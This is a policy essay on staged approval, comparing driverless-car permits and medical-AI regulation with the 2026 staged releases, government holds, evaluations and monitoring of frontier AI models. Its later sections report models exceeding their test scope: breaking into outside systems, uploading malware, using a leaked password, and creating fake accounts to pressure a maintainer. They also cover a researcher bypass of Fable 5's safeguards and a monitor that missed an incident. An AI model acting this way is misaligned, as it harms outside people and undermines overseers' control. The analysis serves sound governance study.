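The rules are more specific about when a company must seek approval again. It needs an amended permit to drive in new areas or on new types of road, change its hours, raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, lift a restriction such as a ban on driving in fog, use a new model of car or change the level of automation. For an ordinary car, each amendment requires 25,000 more test miles and an updated safety case. But a company can make two important changes without an amended permit. It can put many more cars on the road, and it can replace the driving software with a new version. The DMV can order a company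 to shrink its fleet, but only after something has gone wrong.

The DMV approved the expansion of Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and much of Southern California in 2025, and the CPUC approved it in August 2026, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*. Waymo plans to enter these areas gradually, starting with San Diego. Cities have no veto, and KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a campaign by local officials and ride-hail drivers to give cities control.

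### How Cruise lost its permits

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city had objected, and its fire department had recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars obstructing its crews. One commissioner who voted in favour, a former Cruise lawyer, said the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but that he believed in their potential to make roads safer.

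A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was on its way to an emergency. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

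Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played them a video. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that the staff had meant to show all of it, but that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the end. Staff who knew about the dragging had chosen to rely on the video to show it instead of describing it themselves.

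The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC suspended Cruise's passenger permit the same day. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report about the crash with federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis.

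The power to suspend worked well. Unlike the FDA with Makena, the DMV didn't have to win a hearing first, and Cruise couldn't keep its cars on the road by appealing. Having more than one agency investigate also helped, because Cruise's account to the DMV was incomplete. But other cars with the same flaw stayed on the road for three weeks after the crash. The DMV went about ten days without the full video, then took another 11 to decide what to do.

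The new mileage requirement would not have prevented the crash, because Cruise's cars had already driven several million miles without a driver. Better access to evidence might have shortened the delay. Under the current rules, companies sign their permit applications under penalty of perjury, and the DMV can demand video and sensor data after a collision. However, the rules only require a car to store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, and the dragging happened afterwards. The DMV can still ask for later footage, but given what happened with Cruise, the rules should also require companies to keep it.

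### Why 275 million miles?

About 1.09 people die in crashes for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. The rule of three gives 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12 and a half years.

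This is a hard test even for a safe car. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing, because it would cause three deaths on average over that distance. A car with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance, and one with a tenth of the human rate would have a 74% chance. One death doesn't prove that the car is worse than a human driver, but it raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 580 million.

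Showing that a car is better than human drivers by a particular margin can take far more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports that RAND put the distance needed to show a 20% improvement at 5 billion miles. The paper criticises such estimates for using a statistical approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for records with ten or fewer fatal crashes. The 275-million-mile figure doesn't depend on that approximation.

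Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show before release that self-driving cars were safe. A reply on *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that test miles should instead add to the confidence engineers had before the first drive, which is how Bishop and colleagues used them.

The 100,000 miles California requires can't show much about safety by themselves. Human drivers are involved in about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so even a car that injured people ten times as often would have a 46% chance of driving 100,000 miles without injuring anyone. To show with 95% confidence that a car injures people no more often than human drivers do, a company would need about 3.9 million miles without an injury. The required miles are more useful for finding common faults, because companies have to report hard braking, system failures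 and cars that get stuck, all of which happen far more often than injuries.

### Waymo's record

By the end of September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, 31 million of them in the previous three months. At that pace, they would pass 275 million around the end of 2026.

The strongest comparison with human drivers covers the first 56.7 million of these miles. Waymo's researchers published it in 2025 in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They compared Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes on similar streets in the same cities, and adjusted for minor crashes that people never report. Waymo's cars had two crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 13. That is 85% fewer, although with so few crashes the true reduction could be anywhere from 39% to 99%. Injury crashes with other vehicles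 at intersections were 96% less common. Waymo's later figures, for all 127 million miles, show about 90% fewer serious crashes.

Waymo's employees wrote the study, but outsiders can check much of it because companies have to report crashes to NHTSA. Insurance claims, which depend less on Waymo's judgement, also support its findings. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo examined 25.3 million miles of driving and found two injury claims, compared with the 26 expected from human drivers.

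The evidence on deaths is far weaker. By September 2025, at least two people had died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit him. Waymo's cars do not seem to have caused either crash, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison can't simply leave these two out.

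Two deaths in 127 million miles are still too few to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers would have, though the cars have clearly injured far fewer. The deaths work out to about 1.6 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 5.7. The comparison is also biased against Waymo, because the national rate divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles, while Waymo's rate counts each death in full against Waymo's miles, even when another vehicle was involved.

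Some problems don't appear in crash statistics. In late 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars after some of them illegally passed stopped school buses. That December, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across much of the city. So many Waymo cars sent help requests at once that remote staff couldn't keep up, and cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Ten cars would probably have caused little trouble, but the permit rules don't make a company show that its support staff can cope before it adds hundreds more.

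Waymo also used many versions of its software over the 127 million miles, and it drove nearly all of those miles on ordinary streets because it did not offer the public rides on freeways until November 2025. The record is good evidence that Waymo knows how to build and update a safe car, but weaker evidence about any particular new version or about driving at 65 miles per hour.

### Approving medical software before it changes

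Medical software also changes after approval. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) points out that randomised trials have traditionally tested a single treatment, such as a drug, while AI software may update itself after the review. Retraining the software on more scans may improve it, but the FDA based its approval on tests of the old version. American device makers normally have to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which protects patients from bad updates but also delays improvements.

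Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. In the plan, the company lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what result the new version has to achieve, and assesses the risks. For example, the maker of software that detects strokes might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it finds at least as many strokes as the old one in a fresh set of scans. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. A change outside the plan still needs FDA review.

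The FDA had already tried this with Caption Guidance, which it authorised in February 2020 together with a plan for future changes to the product's algorithms. The software tells a nurse how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. In a study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients, and cardiologists could judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber in about 99% of the patients.

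The study shows that the original software worked, but it can't show whether the plan led to good updates. Under these plans, companies keep the test results for each change in their own records, which the FDA can inspect but doesn't review before release. As with Cruise, the regulator depends on the company's honesty, and here it may not see the evidence unless something goes wrong.

A change plan controls what a company can alter, but not how many patients the software reaches. California's permits limit where and when a car can drive, but let the company change its software. A complete system of staged approval for AI would need both kinds of control.

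### Early value assessment in Britain

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments and devices to use. In 2022 it introduced early value assessment for promising technologies that don't yet have enough evidence for a normal recommendation. NICE can recommend such a technology for a limited period, usually a few years, on condition that the company and hospitals collect specified evidence. It then reviews the results and decides whether the NHS should keep using the technology.

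In 2025 NICE conditionally recommended DERM, software that examines photographs of skin lesions, for three years of use. Hospitals can use it for patients urgently referred for suspected skin cancer. It identifies lesions that are unlikely to be cancer, so dermatologists can spend their time on the others. Existing studies suggested it was accurate, but they included few people with black or brown skin, and NICE asked for more evidence on how well it worked for them. NICE's final decision is due in about 2028.

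In 2023 NICE also refused to recommend software that looks for signs of lung cancer in the chest X-rays of patients referred by their family doctors. It found no good evidence on how accurate the software was for those patients, and said the NHS needed more research before using it. Hospitals that already had the software could keep using it only as part of an evaluation, with a clinician also checking the X-rays.

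Early value assessment is closer to a funder's decision than to a licence. A separate regulator decides whether a company can sell a medical device, and a hospital can buy one that NICE hasn't recommended. NICE's conditions still matter because the NHS is by far the largest buyer of health care in the country. As with accelerated drug approval, the company may be slow to collect the evidence, and the fixed period helps only if NICE is willing to withdraw its recommendation at the end.

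Hospitals can also collect some evidence before the software affects any patient's care. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, propose a "silent deployment" in which the software runs on real cases and records what it would have recommended, while doctors treat patients without seeing its advice. Researchers can count how often the software and the doctors disagreed. Doctors would start using the software only if the results met criteria set in advance, and they would still make the final decisions. A silent test can't show whether doctors will trust the software too much once they see its advice, so the next stage is still necessary.

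### What general-purpose models lack

A driverless taxi has one task, and regulators can limit where it does that task. California requires companies to certify that their cars can't drive themselves outside the conditions on the permit. Waymo, for example, can guarantee that its cars can't drive themselves on a street that isn't on its map. DERM also has only one task, which is classifying photographs of skin. By contrast, the same general-purpose model might help one customer plan a holiday and another break into a company's computers. Its developer can forbid the second use and try to block it, but can't guarantee that the model is incapable of it.

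Exposure is also much easier to measure for cars than for AI models. A mile on a busy street is riskier than a mile on an empty one, but 10 million miles in the same city are similar enough that researchers can calculate an injury rate and use it to predict the next 10 million. A developer can count conversations, but a regulator can learn very little from the total, because a million requests for recipes provide almost no evidence about what the model will do when someone asks for help making a virus more infectious.

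Regulators can reasonably judge self-driving cars against human drivers, since a car that injures fewer people than they do is an improvement even if it sometimes crashes. Some uses of general-purpose models have a similar baseline, such as medical advice, which researchers can compare with advice from doctors. But there is no human accident rate for a system that does thousands of jobs at once, and good results in one job don't offset the danger in another. A model could give better medical advice than most doctors and still help a criminal carry out an attack he couldn't have managed alone.

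Change plans would also be hard to apply to a new general-purpose model, because its developer can't write a complete list of tests for emergent capabilities. The maker of stroke software, by contrast, can list the changes it expects and test each one against a known result.

Regulators could still license particular uses. A hospital that builds a triage service on a general-purpose model could start with a silent test and expand as the evidence improved, just as it could with narrower software. That would protect the hospital's patients, but it wouldn't control what other customers do with the same model.

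## How has access to the most capable AI models been staged so far?

California has a permit system for driverless cars, but the United States has no similar system for general-purpose AI models. Developers have still released some of their most capable models in stages, usually on terms they set themselves. In June 2026, the federal government intervened twice to slow these releases.

### Four sizes of GPT-2

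In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it first released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

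Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI was limiting how capable the public model was, not how many people used it, and it couldn't take a version back once released. While the public had the smaller versions, a few outside research groups studied the larger ones. OpenAI described what it had learned in a post announcing the full model and in a report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

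In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. Another group showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the versions already released.

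OpenAI said the small difference between 6.72 and 6.91 made it more inclined to release the full model. That reason was based on evidence, but OpenAI had not said in February what score would keep the model private. Someone worried by the 6.72 could have concluded that the August release had been a mistake. Withholding the model was also achieving less by then, because two computer science graduates had built and published a copy in August using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

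When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers, where it could monitor customers and end their access. It admitted customers from a waiting list until November 2021.

### Mythos Preview goes to defenders first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

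Anthropic gave two main reasons for not releasing the model generally. It did not yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and it expected other developers to have similar models soon. A limited release would give the people who maintain important software a head start on fixing it. The table shows how access changed over the next six months. It draws on Anthropic's announcements, including *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and on Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

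| Date in 2026 | Who gained or lost access | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations got Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, from over 15 countries, became eligible for it | Anthropic |
| 9 June | The public got Fable 5, and a few trusted partners got Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards | Anthropic |
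| 12 June | All customers lost both models | The Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access, and Anthropic then shut out everyone |
| 26 June | Selected US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5 again | The Commerce Department |
| 1 July | The public got Fable 5 back | The Commerce Department had lifted its restrictions the day before |
| 6 October | Security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer blocked requests | Anthropic |

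By the first expansion, on 2 June, the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This was good evidence that the model was useful to defenders but much weaker evidence about misuse, because banks and software companies fixing their own systems have no reason to attack anyone else's. Anthropic dealt with misuse by choosing whom to admit. The new partners had to meet its security requirements, and most of them maintained systems so widely used that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

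Time pressure mattered at least as much as the evidence. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release theirs without safeguards. A power company admitted after that would have lost most of its head start. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools, but after the June expansion it had admitted about 200 organisations.

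In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that general release would require "highly robust safeguards", and that as far as it knew no developer had built them. A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone. The safeguards must have taken more than a week to build, since Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on them during the month before. On 2 June it may also have meant more precise safeguards, which would stop attackers without hindering defenders. Fable 5's classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, blocked many harmless security questions along with the dangerous ones. But Anthropic had never published how well the safeguards had to work before general release, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Fable 5 had met a standard or the company had settled for less.

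In April, Anthropic said it would first launch the safeguards with a model in its less dangerous Opus line and improve them there, much as a drug trial starts at a low dose. This was a sensible way to test them, because attackers who got past them on a weaker model would gain much less.

OpenAI also gives security workers more access than it gives the public. In February 2026 it started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which lifts some of its models' restrictions on security work for people who verify their identity. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and offered the most thoroughly vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests.

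Both companies require applicants to their programmes to show who they are and what work they do, then decide how much of the model each applicant can use. This vetting is quick to operate and can admit many people who would otherwise be wrongly blocked, but a verified employee can still turn dishonest or have their password stolen.

### A voluntary order and a compulsory licence

The government had been preparing a review process of its own. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI". But according to PBS, President Trump cancelled a signing event for the executive order on 21 May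 because he disliked the text and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a revised order on 2 June, without a ceremony.

The order made review voluntary and set no standard for passing. The test for deciding which models to cover is classified, according to the order's Federal Register text. Agencies share results with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn how its model scored, but the public can't check whether the government treats similar models alike. Agencies had 60 days to set this up, until about 1 August, and both of the government's interventions came before then.

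In a binding letter on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even a foreign employee working in its American offices. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it closed both models to everyone.

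The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. It has often sent these letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Mayer Brown, the department relied on two powers in this case. One, under a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers exports that foreign military intelligence services might obtain.

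Both uses were new. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown accepted that the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but found no precedent for using it to cover every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

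The law was also poorly suited to the problem. The danger was that someone would trick Fable 5 into helping with a cyberattack, which an American criminal can do as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the American criminal could have kept using the model while a Canadian hospital lost access.

The government didn't publish the letter, its reasons or what Anthropic had to do to get the restrictions lifted. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the secrecy fed speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, since the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. The article called on the Commerce Department to explain the threat, the steps that would resolve it and whether other companies' models had the same weakness.

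### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's testing suggested that other models had the same weakness. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

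If this is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new, and removing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. But a regulator should want this comparison before it closes a model, because a model is only as dangerous as the help it adds to what people can already get. The government could have been right to act first and compare afterwards if it thought the bypass might expose much more than the researchers had found. It has not published an explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether it thought so.

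Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in talks with the company. Four days later the department dropped the licence requirement for both models. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5, according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

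A specific finding prompted the hold, which led the company to change its product. Government testers examined the change before the public regained access to the model. But nobody had said beforehand what the company had to do, and "significant progress" in a negotiation gives a second company no clear target. Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for when a bypass is serious enough to act on, and has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

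The change also made Fable 5 worse for many people. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for cyber defense. A regulator that counts only blocked attacks will keep asking for stricter classifiers, much as a drug regulator that doesn't pay for trials will keep asking for more of them.

### The GPT-5.6 hold

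In the second intervention, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI complied, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that such a limited release was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

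OpenAI gave the model to about 20 organisations on 26 June and released it to everyone on 9 July. In between, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking with the administration, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. He did not list them there, so it is hard to judge whether they made the model safer.

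Before the limited release, Altman told staff he hoped for a wider one a "couple of weeks later", and it followed after 13 days. Perhaps the tests went as well as he expected. Or the company and the government may have roughly agreed on the length of the wait, so that only a very bad result would have extended it. Thirteen days of use by approved partners can't have produced much evidence about misuse. The limited release was mainly useful for keeping exposure low while the government did its testing.

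The two sides even disagreed about whether anyone had made a decision. Axios' source said that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", that companies decide when to release their models, and that the June order bars mandatory licensing. The order does not authorise such licensing, but it does not prohibit it under other laws either. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

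This ambiguity causes practical problems. When the California DMV suspended Cruise, it was clear which agency had acted and under which rules. OpenAI, by contrast, had no refusal to appeal, and if GPT-5.6 had later caused serious harm, the administration could have said it never approved the release. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported growing confusion among AI companies about what review the government wanted.

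*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, calls the two holds together a "de facto" licensing scheme, as Conner did. ARI's stronger point is that a company's fate shouldn't depend on political whims. In June, one developer lost a model already on sale, while another agreed to a short wait before launch. There may have been good reasons for the difference, such as the reported bypass of Fable 5, but a published rule would have let both companies know what to expect.

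### The September accord

Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies on 29 September, after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord sets out four layers of checks, including outside assessments and independent board-level supervision. Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed it but called it only "a start".

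The companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to try to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Neither account mentions a test that a model must pass before release or a penalty for breaking the agreement, so a bad audit would stop a release only if the developer chose to stop it.

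On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he named no members. Four weeks later, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a task force led by Jay Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, was still shaping the government's relationship with developers. In the meantime, the accord leaves each company to apply its own controls.

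### Before the public sees a model

A developer gives a new model first to its researchers, then to its other staff, then to customers. The internal stages used to seem harmless because nobody outside the company had access. But a model that can act on its own may reach outside systems while researchers are still training or testing it. Unlike a drug still in the laboratory, a model with an internet connection can put people outside the company at risk before its release.

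OpenAI published requirements for this period well before it needed them. Under the company's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability can't go to customers until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches the higher "Critical" level also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal advisory group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

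These requirements affected a real model in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems during testing. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety work.

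This decision comes closer to a proper gate than any other in this history. OpenAI had published the threshold 16 months earlier, a test result suggested that the model might have crossed it, and the company slowed down to its own disadvantage. But the incident would probably have forced a pause anyway, so it is hard to say how much the threshold contributed. OpenAI has since released Astra, which under its framework implies either that the model fell short of the Critical level or that the company's leaders judged the safeguards good enough.

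OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During that pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an aspiration because each more capable model may behave in ways that are hard to predict from the last.

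OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out the current system. OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers | Training runs without live internet access, inside isolated computer systems |
| Internal deployment | OpenAI's staff | Tests of whether the model behaves as intended, and close monitoring |
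| External deployment | Customers | Safeguards against misuse, and against the model's own misbehaviour on a large scale |

OpenAI's system automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But a model could misbehave for days before anyone notices and gives that order, so monitoring matters more than the ability to stop a model quickly.

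It makes sense for staff to use a model before its release, because OpenAI can see how it behaves during real work at a scale small enough to read much of what it does. Employees are also easier to question than customers when something odd happens. But they are mostly trying to get their work done, so OpenAI learns more from them about the model's own misbehaviour than about what criminals would do with it. The review before release therefore needs separate tests by people who are trying to misuse the model.

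The published requirements also leave the company to judge whether a risk has been "sufficiently" minimised, which is the hardest judgement to make. Reasonable people can disagree about it, and OpenAI's leaders, who have the final say, also face pressure from customers and competitors. On the day of the accord, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is accurate, OpenAI's staff spotted the danger in time, but no one had the power to make the company act on it.

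## What evidence could justify releasing a frontier model more widely?

OpenAI's leaders must judge whether a new model's safeguards reduce its risks enough. Their evidence ranges from tests on the company's own servers to records of real accidents, and the most realistic evidence usually comes last, after more people have been exposed to the model.

### What a model can do

Developers and outside evaluators can run capability evaluations before anyone outside the company uses a model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested Claude Mythos 5 before its launch in June 2026. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not find the limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate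 research projects lasting several weeks. This judgement was reasonable, but the tasks alone couldn't have supported it. METR relied on the trend in earlier models, the mistakes it saw and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

Test conditions can also make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks. According to a summary in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), these networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't prove the model could break into a well-defended company. But its performance was still improving after processing 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so an attacker with a bigger budget might get more out of the model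 than the testers did.

### Whether the safeguards hold

If a model can do serious harm, the evidence for releasing it more widely has to show that safeguards would prevent that harm. In 2026 several Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic later checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and those that check autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. Another monitor, which looks for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the worst incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the target was simulated.

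Three incidents are far too few to estimate how often these monitors fail. Anthropic may also have designed the new monitors with these incidents in mind, and attackers will try other methods. Even if a filter blocks a request 99% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A useful safeguard test therefore has to measure how many attempts an attacker can make before the developer closes the account.

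Once a model's weights are open, the developer can't cut off a user's access by closing their account, as OpenAI acknowledges about its own open models. As one possible protection, UK AISI tested leaving dangerous material out of the training data of models that work with proteins. This worked, but the protection didn't necessarily last once someone retrained the model. Tests of safeguards on open models should therefore include retraining the model.

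### Whether people do better with the model

A model that scores well in tests may still be of little help to people, because they ask poor questions and misunderstand the answers. Randomised trials can measure how much a model helps. OpenAI ran one with more than 300 college students preparing for exams, who used either ordinary online resources or one of two versions of ChatGPT's study mode. According to TechDefused, students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. The difference in neuroscience was positive but inconclusive. OpenAI says current research methods don't fully capture how AI affects learning over time.

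The same design can test whether a model helps people do something dangerous. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models for laboratory tasks that mimicked part of the work of making a virus. About 5% of those with AI finished the whole sequence, compared with about 7% of those without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

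This result is reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025. But a trial would need about 360 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%, and this one had fewer than 80 per group. It also didn't test what trained biologists could do with the same help. By the time the results appeared in early 2026, developers had released stronger models.

### What monitoring finds

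Once customers have a model, its developer can see what they try to do with it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Laboratory tests could not have produced this evidence, because it came from people who wanted to cause harm.

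A limited release like GPT-5.6's reaches few of the people who would misuse the model, so it can show how often the model makes mistakes or refuses reasonable requests but very little about misuse. Case studies like Anthropic's also can't show how much misuse went unnoticed.

Rare misuse is hard to pick out even with a good monitor. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 1,000. In a million conversations, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch nine or ten real cases. People have to review all the alarms to find the real cases, so a developer with too few reviewers may learn little from a larger release.

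### When the tests themselves caused harm

The most realistic evidence comes from incidents where a model affected people who had not agreed to take part. Anthropic disclosed three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth in September. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a leaked password from one of them to enter a security company's database.

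AISI had a separate incident in July, in tests where it had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI found that no harm resulted, and it no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

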